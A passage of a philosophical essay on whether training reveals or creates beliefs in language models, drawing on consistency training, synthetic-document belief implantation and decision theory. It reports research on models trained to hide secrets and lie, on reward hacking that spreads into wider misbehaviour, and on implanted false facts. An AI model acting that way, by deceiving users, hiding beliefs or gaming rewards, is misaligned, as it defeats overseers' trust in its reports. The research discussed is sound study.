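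If one repair recovers the belief the model already had, something about the model before consistency training must favor that repair. Perhaps, when asked about the county's budget, the model usually outputs that the money went to another bridge. Doubt about the county's work then fits the model's existing outputs. If nothing favors any repair, the training has settled a previously open question about what the model believes.

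### How consistency training works

Most training scores each answer separately, so a model can do well even if its answers are inconsistent with each other. *Position* (2026) argues that many properties we want from models are relations between answers. Developers can enforce such a relation as a strict constraint, or they can add a penalty to the usual training objective when the model breaks it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as any procedure that encourages similar outputs or internal states across related inputs without requiring labeled target outputs.

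An early example comes from Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. Their method has five steps:

1. Ask the model to write some claims.
2. For each claim, ask it to write further statements that the claim implies or contradicts.
3. Record the probability the model gives to each statement's being true.
4. Among the ways of marking the statements true or false that respect every implication and contradiction, choose the one with the highest product of probabilities.
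5. Fine-tune the model on the statements marked true.

We can apply the fourth step to the bridge. There are four consistent ways to mark the three claims.

| p | If p then q | Not-q | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.224 |
| False | True | True | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144 |
| False | True | False | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.096 |
| True | False | True | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.084 |

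The rule drops the claim that the bridge is too weak, because the model held it with the least confidence. Fine-tuning on the surviving claims then pushes the model toward certainty about them, which is a much larger change than 0.1. The choice is also fragile, because if another wording had produced 0.75 for not-q, the rule would have chosen the second row and the model would have learned that the county never did the work.

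The method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 71.7% to 83.5% on a set of true and false claims about well-known things and people. Without the fourth step, accuracy was 77.5%. Akyürek and colleagues also used 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as two claims about where the actress Zendaya grew up. The untrained model accepted both claims in 34.4% of pairs and the trained model did so in 19.2%, so training removed less than half of these contradictions.

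Their proof that a simplified version of the method improves accuracy gives some support to the view that the method reveals what the model already knew. Suppose the model is right about related questions at least 80% of the time, and that seeing a correct related answer raises its chance of answering a new question correctly from 0.5 to at least 0.625. Since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, training the model on its own answers does not lower its accuracy, and it raises accuracy whenever either figure is higher. The gain comes from connections the model could already make when given the right facts. The proof does not cover questions on which the model's related answers are mostly wrong.

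Bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a different kind of agreement. Researchers ask a question plainly and record the model's answer. They then add something that should make no difference, such as a user's remark that he likes answer A, and fine-tune the model to give its original answer anyway. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared this with their own method, activation consistency training, which makes the model's activations on the altered prompt resemble its activations on the plain one. They also used both methods to stop models from answering harmful requests disguised, for instance, as role-play. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last two rows average two test sets each.

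| | Before | Training on answers | Training on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids a wrong answer that the user suggests | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Complies with disguised harmful requests | 57.5% | 5.7% | 38.1% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 93.8% | 75.5% | 88.3% |

Smaller models gained more on the first test. Gemma 2 27B went from 70.4% to 80.0% with training on answers and to 82.4% with training on activations.

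Consistency training uses the model's own answers as targets, and this matters. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on its own answers, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 89.1%, but training it on answers from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered its accuracy to 66.4%. They describe consistency training as directing a model toward good behavior it already has. This seems right when a user pushes a wrong answer, because the model answered differently without that pressure.

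### Who chooses the repair?

Consistency requires only that a model give the same answer with and without pressure, so a developer could achieve it by training the plain answer to match the pressured one. Irpan and colleagues trained in the opposite direction. For harmful requests, they kept only cases in which the model refused the plain version and answered the disguised one, and they warn that without such a filter the same training could make a model consistently unsafe.

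In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model how it handles a type of request, sampled its actual responses to such a request, and rewarded it when the two matched. For example, Llama-3.1-8B said that it would not respond to requests that exemplify discrimination, and then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. Training can change the model's description, so that it admits it sometimes complies, or its behavior, so that it refuses. A number between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two.

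Training worked in both directions. After Pres and colleagues trained the descriptions, another model could use them to predict refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. After they trained the behavior, the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. If we asked whether the original model was "really" opposed to discrimination, each trained model would give a consistent answer, but the two answers would conflict.

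Another of their experiments looks much more like revealing beliefs than creating them. They trained a model to imitate 100 biased coins, but never stated the bias for half of them. The model could produce sequences of heads and tails that suited these 50 coins but could not say how biased the coins were. They then rewarded it for stating biases that fitted its own sequences, using 40 of the 50 coins. On the ten coins they had left out, the match between stated bias and actual behavior rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. A model trained on the true biases of the 40 coins did about as well, at 0.62. They never rewarded the model's statements about the ten coins, so the improvement must have drawn on something the model had already learned.

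Some researchers use a frozen copy of the model from before this training to determine which way its answers should change. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes training a model to give one verdict on a scenario under several rules at once, where a yes on any rule makes the overall verdict yes. Before training, the frozen model judges each rule separately, twice. If it says yes once and no once on one rule, and no both times on another, an overall yes and an overall no are equally likely, and each earns a reward of 0.5. The old model's separate judgments therefore determine how the overall verdict should change, but someone would still have to argue that they express its beliefs better than its overall verdict did.

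Training a model to stay close to its old version does not always reveal a belief. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep a secret number, they penalized it for moving away from the first choice it reported. The model had probably not chosen a number before that report, so the penalty trained it to stick to a guess.

### Implanting a belief

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers pick a claim, usually a false one, use one model to write thousands of documents that assume it is true, and fine-tune another model on them. This is the clearest case of creating a belief, because the researchers choose claims that the second model rejected or had not encountered before the fine-tuning.

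Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in this way, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, and others concerned earlier events. Some were subtle technical errors, such as a wrong account of how Roman concrete repairs itself, and some were egregious, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. For comparison, they also put the claims in the prompt and tried a technique that edits particular facts directly in the weights. They measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

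- Generality: whether the model uses the claim in other tasks. A model that believes bakers cook cakes at 450°F, not 350°F, should write the higher temperature into code for a smart oven. It should also allow for the heat when it estimates how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.
- Robustness: whether the model keeps the claim when someone challenges it. In one test, the prompt warned the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.
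- Internal representation: whether a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classifies the implanted claim as true.

Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompted and fine-tuned models both used the claims widely. The probe usually classified the claims as true in prompted models, but these models often gave them up when challenged. Fine-tuned models mostly defended the claims, sometimes trying to persuade the opposing model that it was wrong, and giving a fine-tuned Qwen model more time to reason made almost no difference. Results were weaker for the egregious claims. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

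In a stricter test with a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues searched for any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found one that identified most of the falsehoods, but it failed on all the claims about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events. They caution that such a difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the falsehoods. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the direction may reflect that.

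An implanted belief can pass such tests and still lack some of the effects we would expect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task) as acceptable. The models came to describe it favorably. But when they later learned to do it, they also began to misbehave in many other ways, as models do when they learn reward hacking without the documents. Telling the models during this later training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehavior. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents steer later learning predictably when they add new associations, but not when they have to override old ones.

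### A belief or a reflex?

A model trained to say something may not have come to believe it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) consider a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. It might still believe that the sky is blue and be lying, it might sincerely believe that the sky is green, or it might have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex. Researchers who build lie detectors need models that are really lying, so Cooney and colleagues had to find out which was true of their models.

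They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then built 13 of their own. For each, they wrote instructions describing a secret, such as that the user is female and the model must deny knowing this. They recorded how a model behaved with the instructions, had another model make small corrections, and fine-tuned the original model on the results with the instructions removed.

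Cooney and colleagues verified the hidden beliefs in two ways. First, they read the reasoning that the models write before answering. One model, asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, reasoned that the user was female and so chose the feminine "allée", yet denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Second, they gave the models tasks that were unlike those in training and never asked about the belief, but let the models act on it. The models acted on the gender they were trained on in 60% to 78% of these tasks. The second check matters because the training had also shaped the reasoning, so a model could have learned to write "the user is female" by rote.

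They point out that this kind of verification is circular. To show that a model holds a hidden belief, researchers must already have some way of detecting it, so they can verify only those lies that some method can catch.

### How to tell revealing from creating

The bakery translation suggests a way to sort these cases, which is to look at related answers both before and after training.

| | Related answers before training | Related answers after training |
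|---|---|---|
| Training revealed a belief | Fit the belief | Fit the belief |
| Training created a belief | Do not fit it | Fit it |
| Training produced a reflex | Do not fit it | Do not fit it |

Researchers could then collect several hundred clashes like the one about the bridge and use the untrained model's answers to neighboring questions to predict which claim the training will make it give up. With three claims to choose from, guessing would be right a third of the time. The predictions must not use the credences that the training itself uses, because deductive closure training predictably drops the claim the model is least confident in. The ten coins that Pres and colleagues left out come closest to this test. If Qiu and colleagues are right that pretraining has in effect already supplied known answers, searches like ICM mostly reveal existing beliefs too, though their argument is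 more about whether the answers are accurate than about whose beliefs they are.

Agreement between training runs would be another sign. If ten copies of the model, trained in different random orders, all come to doubt the county's work, the weights they started from probably favored that repair. If four doubt the county's work, three doubt that it was enough and three decide that the bridge is strong, the training determined which repair each copy made. Nobody seems to have published this test for consistency training. Akyürek and colleagues averaged the results of three runs, but we can learn little about agreement from average accuracy. Two runs that are each right about 83.5% of claims could disagree about as many as 33% of them. The test also works only if the training data leave the answer open. Models trained on documents about 450°F cakes should all come to the same view, but that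 wouldn't show they held it before training.

Researchers have tested much more thoroughly whether beliefs spread to untrained consequences. Akyürek and colleagues cite the finding that a model trained on "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" often cannot say who Karen Lawrence's child is. In their version of the test, plain fine-tuning got 2.2% of such reversed questions right, and training the model on consequences it wrote itself raised this to 48.3%. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents spread beliefs much further. These results distinguish beliefs from reflexes, but they don't show what the model believed before training. Finding that out would require asking the model the same questions before training.

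Resistance to pressure has the same limitation. Slocum and colleagues' implanted beliefs mostly survived challenge, although the researchers had created them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) trained a single model to believe whatever claim appears in a special tag in its prompt. After training on 10,000 claims, the model acted on new ones without mentioning the tag in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. But it gave the claims up under pressure more easily than models given a separate round of document training for each claim. A more informative test would compare how much training it takes to install and then undo each of the three repairs. We expect a repair that agrees with the rest of what the model has learned to be easy to install and hard to remove.

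### A difference of degree?

For an interpretationist, the three repairs are rival attributions, and training changes the model's behavior until one of them is clearly best. How much of the belief the training created depends on how much better that attribution already fit than its rivals. If doubt about the county's work fit the untrained model's other answers and routes far better than the rivals did, the training revealed a belief and corrected a few inconsistent answers. If the three fit almost equally well, the training largely created the belief. Many cases fall in between, so revealing and creating a belief would differ in degree.

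We already think about people this way. Nadia updated her will but told everyone she was well. If a friend made her face the contradiction and she admitted she was ill, we would say part of her had known all along, because the letter and the will already fitted that belief. If the friend had asked about something she had hardly considered, such as whether the village hall needs a new roof, we would say she made up her mind during the conversation.

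Lewis's principle of charity complicates this, because it requires us to consider what the model's evidence supports. Synthetic documents are false, but they are a kind of testimony, and a model that believes thousands of consistent reports is responding to evidence as a person might. It also makes sense that the inverse cube law did not fully take hold, since the model's earlier training contained far more evidence against it. Consistency training rewards agreement without giving the model new evidence about the bridge. So on Lewis's view, it may be easier to credit a model with a belief that came from synthetic documents than with one that came from consistency training.

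Representationalists would deny that the difference is only one of degree. They would say that the untrained model either had an internal state that represented the bridge as too weak or did not. On their view, training revealed a belief if it strengthened the connection between such a state and the model's answers, and created one if it built a new state. They can allow that training sometimes does some of both, but they would expect to find the answer in the activations and not in a comparison of attributions.

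Sutradhar and Roger raise a more practical objection. They use "belief" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes something, and they hold that behavior alone cannot prove belief. They also rewarded their model for never mentioning the tag in its answer or its reasoning. This raised its score on their main measure of belief but made them trust the measure less, since the model may have just learned not to mention the tag. They looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the claims as false, such as activations that pointed toward words like "wrong", and found almost none. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out signs they missed.

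An interpretationist can accept most of this. A model that has only learned not to mention the tag should show in some other way that it doesn't believe the claim, and this one did when a user pushed back. But if developers trained away each such sign as they found it, the interpretationist would eventually have to say that the model had come to believe the claim, while Sutradhar and Roger would say that they had no tests left that they could trust. Developers who want to keep using consistency as evidence of belief should therefore leave some of their consistency tests out of training.

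## How can several attributions fit a model equally well?

Before any consistency training, three different repairs might fit the trucking company's model about equally well. Asking the model more questions would break some ties like this. But interpreters can often make up for a change in one part of an attribution by adjusting another, and some of the resulting ties are much harder to break.

### Trading beliefs for meanings

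In Davidson's 1974 example, you and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and your friend admires the handsome "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have misjudged the mast's position. But if his eyesight is good and he had a clear view, he may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches, in which case he has made no mistake about this one. You could probably settle the matter by asking him to draw a yawl.

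In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs by. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Pointing at the rabbit doesn't settle which, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one. The linguist could point at an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but she would first have to translate the word for "same", which might mean "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say and still disagree, with no fact to make one of them right. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

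Davidson accepted the indeterminacy but found it less alarming, comparing rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. If Ines changes what she takes Tomo's words to mean, she can compensate by changing the beliefs she attributes to him. Davidson thought the two interpretations would then state the same facts in different ways.

His comparison suggests a test. Two attributions differ only in wording if some rule converts each into the other without changing any prediction. Credences from 0 to 1 and credences from 0 to 100 pass this test. So do two sets of utilities when one is double the other, since they lead to the same choices.

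Language models learned their words from us, so few people will worry that a model's "bridge" means "undetached bridge part". But different combinations of belief and meaning can still explain the same statement. If a model says that heavy trucks can use the Harrow Mill bridge, it may believe that the bridge can carry twenty tons, or it may believe that the limit is lower and count anything over eight tons as heavy.

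### Two patterns in the same behavior

Dennett thought rival interpretations could differ in more than wording. In *Real Patterns* he imagined two observers, Jones and Brown, who see different patterns in the same data. Each treats as noise some of what the other treats as pattern, yet both can make money betting on what comes next.

Suppose Jones and Brown predict which of 100 heavy trucks the trucking company's model will send over the bridge. Jones thinks the model believes the bridge is strong but avoids it in bad weather. Brown thinks the model believes the bridge is weak but risks it when a delivery is urgent. They make the same prediction for 80 trucks and are right about all of them. They disagree about the other 20, and each is right about 10. If they bet a dollar on every truck at even odds, each wins 90 bets, loses 10 and makes $80. If they bet against each other, they break even.

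No formula converts one theory into the other, because they predict different routes for 20 trucks. A better theory might combine the two and predict nearly every route, which would show that Jones and Brown had both missed something. Dennett was concerned with cases where no better theory exists, or where any better one is too complicated to be worth using. He thought that no deeper fact would then make one observer right about the beliefs, and that observers would choose between the patterns on practical grounds. Some philosophers hope that simplicity can settle the choice instead.

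### Trading beliefs for desires

Lena and Omar are considering bets on whether it will rain on Saturday. Lena's credence in rain is 0.5, and a dollar is worth as much to her in wet weather as in dry. Omar's credence is 0.8, but a dollar is worth four times as much to him if it is dry, because he could then spend it at an outdoor fair. For a bet that wins W dollars if it rains and loses L dollars if it doesn't, the expected values are

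Lena: 0.5W − 0.5L

Omar: 0.8W − 0.2 × 4L = 0.8W − 0.8L.

Both are positive exactly when W is greater than L, so Lena and Omar accept the same bets on rain. For any p between 0 and 1, someone who has credence p in rain and values money p/(1 − p) times as much in dry weather as in rain will also accept the same bets.

Ramsey's method would give the wrong credence for Omar. It worked for Mara because she did not otherwise care about the event she was betting on. If Omar's preference for tea over coffee is also four times as strong in dry weather, he won't mind whether he gets tea if it rains and coffee if it's dry, or the reverse, and we would conclude that his credence in rain was 1/2.

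Economists and statisticians call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives a person's probabilities from her choices, but only by assuming that a prize is worth the same to her whatever happens. Robert Aumann objected in a 1971 letter to Savage that money and pleasures may mean much less to a man if his wife dies in a dangerous operation. In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that even the choice of currency can matter. If exchange rates depend on what happens, a trader may seem to have one set of probabilities when we assume that dollars have a constant value, and another when we assume that yen do.

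We could still learn a lot about Omar in other ways. If he read a forecast that gave an 80% chance of rain, Lewis's principle of charity would favor the higher credence. We also know why people like fairs.

### When we know neither beliefs nor desires

Interpreters know much less about a language model's desires than about an animal's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two usually lets us make reasonable guesses about the third. We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we can assume it wants to eat, escape, fight or mate. With a language model we are usually unsure about both beliefs and desires, so attribution is "very underdetermined".

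In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, a user asked the model Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, told it that a correct answer would help him build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. If the model gives a wrong letter, it may know the right answer and want to mislead the user, it may want to refuse while still following the format instruction, or it may not know the answer. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then added that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, which makes it unlikely that it was trying to deceive him. But Smith and colleagues allow that it may have wanted to deceive him and been unable to suppress its tendency to add a disclaimer.

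We often settle such questions about people by trusting what they do over what they say. This is harder with a model that only converses, because all its actions are utterances. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that act, such as coding agents. A model that plans routes for a dispatcher gives an interpreter similar evidence.

Prompts can also leave it unclear whether a model's beliefs have changed or it is only role-playing. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to stop Gemini from saying so. But when they gave Gemini a character from the MASK benchmark, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They take this as evidence that the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. They considered whether Gemini was just following instructions, but prompts that openly asked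 it to pretend did not have the same effect.

Mistakes in turning beliefs into actions add a further unknown. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the model gpt-oss-20b in a tiny grid world, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. When it walked into a wall, it might not have known the wall was there, might have wanted the wrong thing, or might have had the right beliefs and goals but still chosen badly. In three such failures they examined closely, the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked.

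Okcu and colleagues also estimated how much the model valued each position from the moves it made. After the model had reasoned, these estimates predicted 45% of its moves in new positions, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. They caution that their measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of each failure, even though the world contained only 142 possible situations and they knew the best move in every one.

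### What a successful test shows

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* shows that a model's reported credences can conflict with its decisions even if we know nothing about its desires. Suppose a model states the probability that each patient is ill and, in a separate conversation, decides whether to diagnose the illness. The stated probabilities must pass two tests.

One test is whether they include everything the model's decisions reveal about the patients:

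Pr(ill | report, decision) = Pr(ill | report).

Suppose the model reports a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 are ill but only 10 of the others are, the model's decisions distinguish between patients for whom it reported the same probability, so the decisions used information missing from the reports.

The other test is monotonicity, which Smolin and Wilder took from this paper. With more than two possible actions, it requires the model to shift toward those that are relatively better for ill patients as the reported probability rises. We don't need to know the model's utilities in advance, only that some set of utilities would make sense of the shift.

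The paper proves that the reports pass both tests if and only if a roughly rational agent that really had those credences could have produced the same data. A roughly rational agent can choose with some randomness, as long as it favors options with higher expected utility.

The proof needs one restriction on desires. Utilities may depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the rest of the patient's profile. Otherwise we could explain any decision without mentioning beliefs, by saying that the model just likes to diagnose patients with that profile. The paper concedes that no observation can distinguish a model whose preferences happen to track illness from one that has beliefs about illness, and it chooses to call the information a belief.

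The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks, giving 16 combinations. The reports left out some information in all 16. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama and 5% or 6% for the others. Decisions clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations and in the wrong direction in one.

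Even a model that passed both tests might not have the credences it reported. The paper compares passing to "failing to falsify" the report, and notes that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting. When there are two possible outcomes, the second test uses only the order of the reports. If a model with credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 always reported half of each, its reports of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4 would do exactly as well as the true figures. An interpreter could explain the same decisions by attributing lower credences and a greater fear of missing an illness. The same trade made Omar look like Lena, and it affects what we can ask of an honest report.

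### Agreement now, disagreement later

Two attributions can also fit everything we have seen but make different predictions about cases we haven't seen. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt imagine a medical AI that wants as many patients as possible to recover and knows exactly how well two treatments work in its usual patients. Some patients then start taking a second drug that improves their blood pressure. The table shows the recovery rates the AI would expect with each of two causal models, X and Y.

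| | Usual patients, X or Y | On the second drug, X | On the second drug, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

X and Y agree about every combination of treatment, blood pressure and recovery in the usual patients, so we couldn't tell from any record of the AI's past work which one it has. They disagree about patients whose blood pressure is naturally poor, because nobody has seen how those patients would respond if it were good. According to X, treatment A would cure none of them in that case and B would cure two thirds. According to Y, A would cure all of them and B none.

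The record still limits what the AI could think about patients on the second drug. It could think B is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when such limits are tight enough to rule out a decision. They are more likely to be that tight when the new circumstances were already common in the AI's usual work.

### When competence reveals a model of the world

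Some of the same researchers have also shown that the behavior of certain agents leaves very little room for competing attributions. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that anyone who can watch a sufficiently capable agent pursue enough different goals can work out how its environment behaves.

Suppose a delivery agent works in a simulated county where each attempt to drive up a snowy hill either succeeds or leaves the truck at the bottom. To find out what its behavior implies about the chance of success, we give it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then succeed on at most 60 of 100 attempts, or turn right and then succeed on more than 60. An agent that is good at achieving goals chooses the direction with the more likely outcome. We then raise the threshold from 60 until the agent starts to turn left. If this happens at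 70, we estimate that each attempt has a 70% chance of success.

Richens and colleagues calculate how wrong this kind of estimate can be. If the true probability is P, the agent can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, and its failure rate relative to the best possible agent is at most δ, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07.

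The method also limits how much the agent's desires can distort our estimate of its beliefs. If the agent cared four times as much about the left-hand goal, it would start to turn left at 66, so our estimate would only fall to about 0.66. An equally strong preference shifted our estimate for Omar from 0.8 to 0.5. The shift is smaller here because the agent makes many independent attempts. If it were unsure whether a bridge could carry a truck at all, 100 crossings would probably all succeed or all fail, and its preferences could distort our estimate as much as Omar's did.

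In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved that if an agent keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment, we can recover an approximate causal model of that environment from its decisions. In the medical example, an AI that still chose the best treatment when patients took other drugs would have to favor A or B for patients on the second drug, and this would show whether X or Y described it better. This does not conflict with the result from Bellot and colleagues, which concerns what we can tell about an AI we have watched only in its usual work.

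### Do language models meet the conditions?

The 2025 theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see everything relevant, does not choose at random, and is competent at goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent reveals nothing about the probabilities if it pursues only immediate results. The 2024 theorem assumes that we know the agent's utility function and that its decisions do not affect the environment.

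Researchers have relaxed some of these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that see only part of their environment and choose partly at random, as language models usually do. The failure rate must then be below one half. An agent that chose between left and right by tossing a coin would fail half the time, and we could learn nothing about the hill from its choices. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that failed completely at some goals. It still recovered accurate probabilities on average, as long as the agents did well at most long goals.

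Lack of competence is a bigger obstacle. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that pretrained language models have significant difficulty generating plans, especially for complex problems. The studies it cites as evidence date from 2023 and 2024, so the strongest current models probably do better, but a better average does not establish a low failure rate across a range of goals. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a more modest result that may suit language models better. If an agent can reliably carry out basic instructions, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, it must have a model of the parts of the world that matter for those instructions.

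We also have to know what the agent is trying to do. In the hill example, we set the goal and assumed that the agent adopted it. Smith and colleagues' examples show that this assumption is uncertain for a language model, which may follow an instruction, play a role or pursue something else.

Finally, the world model we recover may not be what the agent believes. The main theorem recovers the true probabilities, because the agent could not be so competent if its behavior did not reflect them, so it would not help us find a false belief, such as Karl's belief that the bridge is still standing. Richens and colleagues offer another version for this purpose, which recovers the agent's own world model by assuming that the agent does nearly as well as possible by that model's standards. But this assumes that the agent has a world model and acts consistently on it, which is close to what Davidson's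 and Dennett's interpreters assume.

Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, encodes a world model. They do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan or knows what the model contains. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as containing one. A representationalist would therefore want more evidence. An interpretationist should be more impressed, since the theorems show that behavior alone can sometimes rule out nearly every rival attribution.

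### Which ties matter?

| Kind of tie | How the attributions differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redescription | Only in wording | Credences from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 |
| Ignorance | About something that further evidence could settle | The medical AI's view of patients on the second drug |
| Indeterminacy | About something that no further evidence could settle | Jones's and Brown's theories, if there is no better one |

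Two attributions may fit a model equally well because they describe the same thing in different ways, which is harmless. They may also fit equally well because we don't have enough evidence to tell them apart. This can be dangerous, because the two attributions may predict different behavior in a situation that nobody has tested. It also gives us a reason to run more tests.

Some cases are hard to classify as ignorance, indeterminacy or redescription. Quine thought there was no fact about which translation of "gavagai" was right, while Davidson would say the translations described the same facts. Lena's and Omar's bets on rain don't distinguish them, but forecasts and fairs are evidence too, so I would count their case as ignorance. Someone who thinks credences are just betting dispositions would have to call it indeterminacy or redescription.

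Indeterminacy does not always matter. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a man arrives at the office without his keycard and says he left it at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes he left it in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, but he will look for it at home in any case.

It is usually hard to show that a tie between attributions is indeterminate, because someone can always propose another test. One of the better candidates for an indeterminate tie comes from Luo and colleagues' guessing game, in which the models had probably not chosen anything. Suppose a model's answers so far fit both a cat and a dog. We could keep asking questions until only one animal fit, but the questioning itself would probably have settled what the model had "chosen".

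## Can naturalness or simplicity choose between rival attributions?

Jones and Brown attributed beliefs that somebody might hold. Most of the attributions that fit a system's behavior are much stranger. We could say that the trucking company's model believes the Harrow Mill bridge will hold until 2900 and then turn to glass, and none of its routes would count against this. Lewis thought an attribution like this is wrong even if it fits everything the subject does, partly because of the belief it attributes.

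### Cats and cherries

Hilary Putnam argued against a strong form of realism by systematically reinterpreting words. Suppose a rule pairs every object in the world with exactly one object, and no two objects share a partner. The rule pairs a certain truck with the Moon and the bridge with a teapot. We reinterpret "the truck" as a name for the Moon and "the bridge" as a name for the teapot. We then reinterpret "is on" so that it holds between two objects exactly when the object the first replaced is on the object the second replaced. "The truck is on the bridge" is now about the Moon and a teapot, but it is true in the same circumstances as before. We can reinterpret every word this way at once, so that "cat" applies to cherries, as in PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, without changing any sentence's truth value.

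An interpreter who knew only which sentences a speaker accepts could not use truth or consistency to choose between these interpretations, because the original and the swapped version always do equally well on both. The obvious reply is that cats, not cherries, cause us to say "cat". Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and that we can reinterpret "cause" along with everything else.

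Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought this answer was confused. If a causal link fixes reference, a correct interpretation has to respect the link itself, and making our sentence about the link come out true is not enough. This seems right, although Lewis doubted that the constraint we need is a causal one.

### A void beyond the horizon

Putnam's argument concerns words, but a similar one applies directly to beliefs. Lewis sketched it in 1983, and Williams worked it out in detail in *Representational Scepticism* (2016).

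In Williams's example, Karl hits one end of a seesaw so that the banknotes on the other end fly within his reach. We would normally say that Karl believes he lives in an ordinary world and wants money. We could instead say he believes the world is ordinary only for a few hundred miles around him, with nothing beyond, and wants money in a world like that. Both attributions explain why he hits the seesaw.

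We can check whether this works for everything Karl might do by assigning numbers to his credences and values. Suppose Karl thinks the void would be dreadful and that hitting the seesaw there would waste his effort. Each cell in the table gives his credence in a possibility and the value he puts on it.

| | Ordinary attribution | Swap the two "hits" rows | Swap everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world, hits | 0.49, worth 5 | 0.01, worth −110 | 0.01, worth −110 |
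| Ordinary world, doesn't hit | 0.49, worth 0 | 0.49, worth 0 | 0.01, worth −100 |
| Void, hits | 0.01, worth −110 | 0.49, worth 5 | 0.49, worth 5 |
| Void, doesn't hit | 0.01, worth −100 | 0.01, worth −100 | 0.49, worth 0 |

According to evidential decision theory, we should judge an action by how good things are on average if we learn that the person has done it. In all three columns, hitting is then worth 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × (−110) = 2.7 and not hitting is worth −2, so Karl hits in each. In general, we can group together the possibilities that agree about everything Karl could see or do, and rearrange his credences and values within each group without changing how he acts. This still holds when he gets new evidence, because evidence can only rule out whole groups.

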